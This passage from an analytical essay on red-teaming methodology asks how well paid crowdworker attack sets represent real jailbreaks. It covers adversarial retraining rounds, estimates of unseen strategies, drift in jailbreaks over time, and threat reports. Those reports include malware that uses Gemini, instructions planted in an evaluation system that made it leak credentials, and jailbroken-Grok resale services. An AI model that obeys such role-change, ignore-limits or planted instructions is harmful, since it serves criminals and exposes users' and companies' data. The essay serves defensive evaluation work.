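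The later hate speech rounds are consistent with this. Vidgen and colleagues found that agreement fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. They think this is partly because the annotators were writing subtler hostility, which people tend to disagree about. But agreement doesn't always fall. Goldzycher and colleagues clarified their definition of hate speech after the first round and told annotators to avoid borderline cases. Agreement on newly written entries rose from 0.83 to 0.99 and was 0.89 in the last round.

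Shirali and colleagues also ask whether more rounds always help when every case has a clear answer. They assume that workers can find all of a classifier's mistakes and that each retrained classifier misclassifies at most a fraction ε of its training data. The classifiers from all rounds then decide the final answer by majority vote. If the initial data resemble the cases of interest closely enough, three rounds reduce the error from around ε to around ε². For example, an ε of 10% gives an error on the order of 1%.

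Improvement isn't guaranteed beyond three rounds. The researchers prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are. This happens because of forgetting. Each batch of new mistakes takes up part of the training data, so a classifier can start getting older cases wrong again and still do well overall.

This is a worst case, and the model in the 20-round study kept improving well after the third round. But the 2019 experiment shows a sign of forgetting, because after the second retraining the filter missed some attacks that it would have caught before. Every message from the third round had got past the filter retrained after round 2, but the filter retrained after round 1 would have caught 22 of the 100 in the test sample.

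#### Rounds against chatbots

There is less published evidence on repeated rounds against chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) describes multiple rounds of red teaming by employees, contract workers and outside companies over several months. For the smallest version of the chatbot, a score for how easily attackers could make it break its rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45. With each new version, the developers also checked how many of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise now failed.

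Without an unchanged version of the chatbot for comparison, the falling score could mean that the chatbot became safer, the attackers became less inventive, or both. Retesting old prompts avoids this problem because the prompts stay the same. But a high pass rate would show only that the developers had fixed known failures.

Developers can also automate the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one trained by self-play, in which attacker and target improve by competing. In scenarios where people had already written attacks to hijack an AI agent, its attacks succeeded much more often than theirs. The researchers caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. Changing the format similarly led to new attacks on the offensive-message filter, which had been trained on three rounds of attacks of another kind.

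### Convergence and diversification

While the chatbot stays the same, an attack that has just succeeded is likely to succeed again, so workers copy it and their attacks become more alike. When the developer retrains the chatbot, that attack may stop working, and workers have to try different ones.

In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, annotators' strategies clearly converged. Like some of Anthropic's workers, they reused templates, changing only the group they insulted. They said templates helped them cover many groups and raise their own success rates. The researchers banned templates, partly because a classifier quickly learns to recognise them. These annotators were trained and earned £16 an hour, so paying crowdworkers by the task isn't the only reason people use templates.

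Automated attackers can converge on topics as well as strategies. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reports that its attacker tended to abandon topics where it rarely succeeded and move to easier ones. If a target becomes safer on one topic, such an attacker may stop testing that topic just when the developer needs to know whether the improvement is real.

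The 20-round study is the best evidence that retraining can counteract this. Its rounds were also shorter than those in the hate speech study, at 550 statements instead of about 10,000 entries, so workers had less time to reuse a trick that worked. The tasks and workers differed too, so this comparison can't establish that shorter rounds produce more variety. A developer could test whether they do by collecting the same total number of attacks in short rounds and in long ones.

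Changing the task is another way to diversify. Goldzycher and colleagues gave their annotators a different kind of help in each round:

- In the first, annotators wrote whatever they liked.
- In the second, they checked translated English attacks and could write new ones inspired by them.
- In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the filter had wrongly flagged.
- In the fourth, they edited earlier entries to turn hate speech into harmless text or the reverse.

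When the researchers trained on the same number of examples from each round, the rounds with more handwritten examples helped more. A mixture of all four rounds gave the most consistent improvement. The benefit of varied tasks is hard to separate from that of retraining, because both changed from round to round.

#### More varied does not mean more realistic

When the filter is retrained between rounds, crowdworkers have to find messages that the latest version misses, whether or not real users would write them. Someone who keeps trying to get past the same filter has to do something similar, so messages from later rounds may more closely resemble those of determined attackers. But they can also become less like those of casual users. By the third round of the offensive-message experiment, only 12 messages in 1,000 contained profanity, which real users often send to chatbots.

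In the third round, Vidgen and colleagues began sending annotators to find hateful content online, to try to keep the data realistic. Annotators had to change this content substantially before using it. Hateful entries in that round fooled the filter 35.1% of the time, up from 29.7% in the second round, even though the researchers had retrained the filter. The overall fooling rate still fell because harmless entries, which annotators wrote to trigger false alarms, succeeded much less often.

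This suggests that real material contained methods the annotators hadn't thought of, even though the researchers had given them a list of known weaknesses in the second round. The annotators may also have improved with practice, and some apparent successes may have been disputed cases. For chatbots, the equivalent would be to give workers jailbreaks from online communities to adapt in each round.

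### Estimating what nobody has tried yet

Before paying for another round, a developer can use the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed to help estimate how many strategies are still missing. Strategies that appear only once or twice are the best clue to how many haven't appeared at all. Similar methods have been useful outside ecology. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a study of how many theorems language models have learned, cites a 1976 paper on how many words Shakespeare knew.

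Suppose workers write 1,000 attacks, each using one strategy. Labellers find 40 strategies, of which 10 appear once and 5 appear twice.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next attack will use a new strategy:

*share of attacks using new strategies ≈ strategies seen once / attacks = 10 / 1,000 = 1%*

If we remove one of the 1,000 attacks at random, its strategy will be missing from the other 999 only if it was one of the 10 attacks whose strategy appears once. The chance of this is 1%. Comparing the next attack with the 1,000 already collected is nearly the same as comparing the removed attack with the other 999, so the next attack has about a 1% chance of using a new strategy.

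Another method, Chao1, estimates the total number of strategies:

*total ≈ strategies seen + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice) = 40 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 50*

Each strategy would appear some average number of times, λ, in a sample of this size. If attacks are independent, a rare strategy has a chance of about *e*^(−λ) of never appearing, λ*e*^(−λ) of appearing once and λ²*e*^(−λ)/2 of appearing twice. Adding these chances over all strategies gives the expected numbers unseen (*f*₀), seen once (*f*₁) and seen twice (*f*₂). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, *f*₁² can't exceed 2*f*₀*f*₂, so *f*₀ is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). In the example, that makes at least 10 unseen strategies. The true number could be much higher if some strategies are far rarer than others.

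The two results are compatible. The workers have found at most about 80% of the strategies in their repertoire, but those strategies account for about 99% of the attacks they would write. If they have not yet found 10 strategies, and those 10 together make up 1% of attacks, each accounts for an average of about one attack in 1,000.

Chao1 depends heavily on a few small counts. The estimate would be 65 if only 2 strategies had appeared twice, and 45 if 10 had. A labeller who gives a familiar strategy a new name also increases the number of strategies seen once, which raises both estimates.

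#### Why the estimates apply only to these workers

Both methods assume that future attacks will come from the same source as past ones. Suppose that 20% of real attacks use ciphers but none of the workers would ever think of using one. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of attacks that use a strategy missing from the paid set would still be 1%. If the other 80% of real attacks used the same mix of strategies as the workers' attacks, the actual share among real attacks would be almost 21%.

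The estimates also depend on the target, instructions and format. After the third round against the offensive-message filter, they could have described only attacks made in a single message, not those that became possible once workers could continue a conversation. Retraining also changes how often workers use each strategy, so a developer should calculate the estimates separately for each round, rather than pool rounds, and treat them as describing only that round.

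Even within the same group of workers, attacks aren't independent. A few people may write most of them, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and a trick that one person uses 30 times looks common in the data even if nobody else has thought of it.

Counting workers instead of attacks gives a better estimate of how many strategies a new person would add. Suppose that 20 workers wrote the 1,000 attacks, 50 each. Ten strategies appear once, and another 14 appear several times but come from only one worker each, so 24 strategies have a single user. By the same reasoning as before, a new worker would bring about 24 / 20 = 1.2 new strategies. The calculation based on attacks predicts that only 0.5 of that worker's 50 attacks would use a new strategy. If exactly two workers used each of another eight strategies, applying the Chao1 formula to workers gives a total of 40 + 24² / (2 × 8) = 76 strategies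 instead of 50.

This dependence mattered in the hate speech study. The filter did well in the second round when the same annotators had written both the training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on annotators whose work they had left out of training. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators. A developer can do the same with strategies by setting aside some workers and counting how many of their strategies the others never used. The developer still needs attacks written by real users to find strategies that none of the workers would use.

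## Whether real attacks change after collection has stopped

A paid attack set stays the same after collection ends, while real users go on attacking newer versions of the chatbot. A set that matched their attacks when it was collected could therefore become unrepresentative. The best evidence on how quickly this happens comes from jailbreaks that people shared in 2023.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

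In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how long a jailbreak detector stays accurate. Measuring this directly would have required a company's private traffic, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection Shen and colleagues had gathered online.

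The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted them up or down. Using 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers reconstructed how the votes for 76 jailbreaks changed over time. Votes don't show how often people used a jailbreak, so the researchers simulated ten uses a day. Each simulated user was equally likely to be a novice, who tended to choose a well-known jailbreak, or an experienced user, who tended to choose one that was quickly gaining votes. The chance of choosing jailbreak *i* was:

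*pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)*

Here *m* is the number of jailbreaks on the site that day. For a novice, *w* is a jailbreak's upvotes minus its downvotes. For an experienced user, *w* is the rate at which that difference is rising. Negative values count as zero.

In the simulation, one jailbreak after another became popular and accounted for a large share of the daily attacks. The top-ranked jailbreak on 9 June 2023, for instance, told the chatbot that it was in a special developer mode. Real changes were probably more gradual than the simulated ones, because the researchers ignored a jailbreak's votes before the day they judged it to have gone viral.

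The detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. When retrained every week, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period. This required no human labels after the first month, because the detector trained on its own labels for each week's messages. Human labels gave no better results. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's.

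Self-labelling worked less well when the researchers started with only one week of human-labelled data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector missed in that case, at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | Detector's own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The 5.5% probably understates how often the detector missed new jailbreaks, because some of the later attacks used jailbreaks it had seen in the first month. If half of the later attacks did and the detector caught all of those, it missed 11% of the rest.

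The data also cover a narrow range of attacks. The researchers kept only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with any harmful request. They removed 1,036 role-play prompts, many of them long stories meant to produce explicit content, although the most frequently used jailbreak in WildChat was of this kind. Gradual change within one kind of attack lowered the original detector's performance by a few percentage points, but even the regularly retrained detector missed most attacks of two automated types that were absent from its training data, catching only 9% of one and 12% of the other.

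### New strategies and new proportions

Real attacks can change because people adopt new strategies or because they use existing ones in different proportions. The invented chatbot from the first section fails on 2% of direct requests, 10% of role plays and 30% of requests in disguised wording. If these make up 40%, 40% and 20% of real attacks, 10.8% of attacks succeed. If half of the people who used role play then switch to disguised wording, the shares become 40%, 20% and 40%, and the overall rate rises to 14.8%. An old set of paid attacks can still give the right overall rate if the developer reweights it using recent logs.

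Suppose instead that 90% of attacks still follow the original mix, while the other 10% hide instructions in uploaded files and succeed half the time. The true success rate is then 0.9 × 10.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14.7%. Reweighting the old set would still give 10.8%, because that set contains no attacks through files.

A finished set of paid attacks can become unrepresentative because real users change how often they use each strategy or because they adopt new ones. Only the first change can be corrected for without collecting new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* doesn't show which was more common in 2023, because the researchers tracked individual jailbreaks without labelling their strategies, and a newly written jailbreak may well use an old strategy.

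### Updates, sharing and automated search

Real attacks change partly because companies update their models and filters. These updates make any particular jailbreak less effective, but people keep finding other ways past the safety training. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how jailbreaks progressed from commands that contradicted the developer's instructions to fictional characters and worlds, and later to pictures made of letters and symbols, and to attacks spread over several messages.

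New strategies seem to have added to the old ones more than replaced them. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-sponsored hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security expert and made up a research project to explain their questions. Hobbyists were already assigning characters to chatbots in the winter of 2022–23.

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can also try it on another company's model. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt produced graphic images in both ChatGPT and Grok without explicitly requesting them.

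Sharing jailbreaks mainly changes how common each strategy is, because a copied or slightly refined jailbreak usually uses the same strategy as the original. Websites became the main source of new jailbreaks in late 2023. Shen and colleagues think this was because people had begun to offer language models packaged with prompts as a service.

Automated search can find wording that people would be very unlikely to write, but the 2026 reports from Google and Anthropic contain more evidence of attackers automating their other work than of automated searches for jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a hacking group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software weaknesses. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. An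 attacker could use a similar loop against a chatbot's filters. On the practice site Crucible, people who automated their attacks succeeded more often than those who worked by hand.

### Attacks that don't fit in a chat window

Paid workers in a conversation-only exercise can type messages to a chatbot and read its replies. Since 2025, attackers have used models in ways this set-up can't reproduce. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using AI agents to carry out cyberattacks as well as to get advice.

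The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes malware called HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025. The program sends Gemini a fixed request for a piece of code, then runs that code to download more malware. The request isn't malicious by itself, so a reviewer who saw only the request and reply would probably think someone was getting ordinary help with programming.

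In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an analysis of PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, Gemini returns instructions for where to tap or swipe, and the malware carries them out. The prompt gives the model a harmless role to get past its safeguards. No conversation in a set of paid attacks would involve a model operating somebody else's phone, but a labeller would probably call this prompt role play and might conclude that any paid set with role play covers it.

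An attacker may not need to contact the model as a user. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The instructions made the system reveal its credentials, including keys for using several companies' models at the vendor's expense. The criminal then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

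Some attackers also have new goals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce while answering, which others could use to train a competing model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of over 100,000 prompts with a similar aim, in which one instruction merely told Gemini to think in the user's language. A crowdworker asked to make a chatbot behave badly could have typed these prompts but would have had little reason to.

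Paid testing has begun to adapt. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI tests models as agents that write and run code. Scale AI judges whole conversations because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Yet in September 2026 it compared six models on a set of 1,849 single messages. People wrote these using 20 different tactics, but a single message can't contain an attack split across several messages.

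### Jailbroken access for sale

People who want forbidden answers can now pay someone else to supply the jailbreak. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, investigates a website called Kriminal. Its paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month, and the cheapest includes about 200 messages. Kriminal presents itself as an independent, uncensored AI, but its website's code lists Grok as the main model. The service adds the same instructions to every request, telling the model to take on a new identity and ignore its limits.

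Kriminal's customers type plain requests, and the service adds a jailbreak before sending them to Grok. Kriminal claims to have more than 2,300 active users, so Grok's developer might see thousands of people's requests arrive through one account, all with the same jailbreak. The strategy resembles jailbreaks that hobbyists were sharing in early 2023, so the service does more to let more people use the strategy easily than to change it.

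Similar services have appeared since at least early 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* mentions a tool built on Grok and posted on a criminal forum in February 2025. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a commercial hacking tool that runs on jailbroken Claude models. Some sellers offer an alternative to jailbreaking, such as the uncensored AI service that Markovic (2026) describes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*.

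### How much a new strategy matters

Many real attackers paste in copied jailbreaks or ask plainly rather than inventing new attacks. Creo and colleagues found that the complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed stable. Piet and colleagues gave Mistral, a model with weak safeguards, prompts from WildChat and read the roughly 1,200 that led to toxic replies, finding only 54 jailbreaks. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, even malicious users most often use chatbots for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

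A rare strategy hardly affects the overall failure rate. If 0.1% of attacks use it, it accounts for at most 0.1 percentage points of that rate, even if it always works. A developer who only wants the overall rate could reasonably keep using an old set of crowdworkers' attacks, as long as new strategies are still rare in recent logs.

But the failure rate counts every success equally, and some do far more harm than others. The expected harm per attack is:

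*sum over strategies of (share of attacks) × (failure rate) × (average harm per success)*

Suppose that ordinary attacks succeed 10% of the time and each success does one unit of harm. One attack in 10,000 uses a new strategy that succeeds half the time and does 10,000 units of harm per success, perhaps because a capable criminal uses it to steal data from many companies. Averaged over all attacks, ordinary attacks then contribute about 0.1 units of harm per attack and the new strategy contributes 0.5. A set of paid crowdworkers' attacks without that strategy would miss five-sixths of the expected harm, although its estimate of how often attacks succeed would be almost right.

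An attack strategy that one person invents may spread, because the inventor can sell others access to something they couldn't have devised themselves. For severe harms, a developer therefore needs to know whether anyone can make an attack work, even if few people are using it yet.

Capable attackers don't always need new strategies, though. The hackers who posed as security experts used a very old one. Attackers can also switch to less protected models. In their September test, Oathout and colleagues found that the worst-performing open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave usable help on 44% of the prompts, compared with less than 16% for every leading closed model and less than 1% for the best two. As a company's chatbot becomes harder to attack, some people will probably leave for easier models, so the mix of attacks in its logs could change even if nobody changes strategy.

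### Keeping the sample current

#### Monitoring live traffic

A company that monitors its own traffic can see attacks as they happen and measure how common each strategy is. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google recognised the 100,000-prompt campaign in real time and uses what it learns from misuse to improve Gemini and its filters.

Rare strategies still take time to find. A company that reads 500 randomly chosen attacks a month would need six months to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that makes up 0.1% of all attacks.

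Piet and colleagues developed a way to look for unfamiliar jailbreaks directly. When OpenAI's moderation tool flags a reply as harmful, a program separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt and replaces it with ten others in turn. If the surrounding text gets many of those answered too, it is probably a jailbreak. Two types of automated attack had usually evaded the detector, and this method caught 40% of one and 59% of the other. But because it examines only prompts with flagged replies, it misses jailbreaks whose replies look harmless.

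Outside researchers have to wait for companies to publish. On 30 September, about twelve weeks after the earliest activity, OpenAI disclosed the attempts to extract its models' reasoning. Anthropic's September report includes cases from the previous December. Developers can learn about new strategies from such reports, but the reports describe selected cases, so they can't be used to update proportions.

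Monitoring also requires inspecting private conversations, most of them innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that received 10 million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Asking for consent, as WildChat did, is fairer to users but probably drives away criminals.

A company can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) cites a count of 6,644 openly uncensored models on one website, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Even on a company's own service, it can be hard to tell who is attacking. Anthropic found criminals using stolen keys, which makes their activity look like the legitimate owner's. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that keep registering new accounts, so one attacker can look like many. Resellers can also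 obscure the number of attackers, because several people using the same reseller can look like a single user.

#### Contests and new collection

Standing contests largely avoid the privacy problem, because contestants know that the organisers will study their attacks. Organisers can also build a contest around a new format, as Gray Swan has done with instructions hidden in web pages, but they have to think of the format first. A criminal who earns money from a secret jailbreak has little reason to submit it to a contest. A few criminals may also do authorised security work, though. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also extorted.

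A developer can also pay workers to attack again. The 2023 results suggest new examples every month or two may be enough as long as attacks change gradually, but those examples were real jailbreaks. Crowdworkers who don't follow jailbreak communities might write the same kinds of attack as before unless the developer gives them recent ones to adapt.

A developer that adds file uploads or lets its chatbot use tools should collect attacks on those features before release, because success rates that have levelled off in ordinary conversations are weak evidence about a new format. The developer should also rerun some of the old attacks on each new version of the chatbot, as Llama 2's developers did, to separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the attacks.
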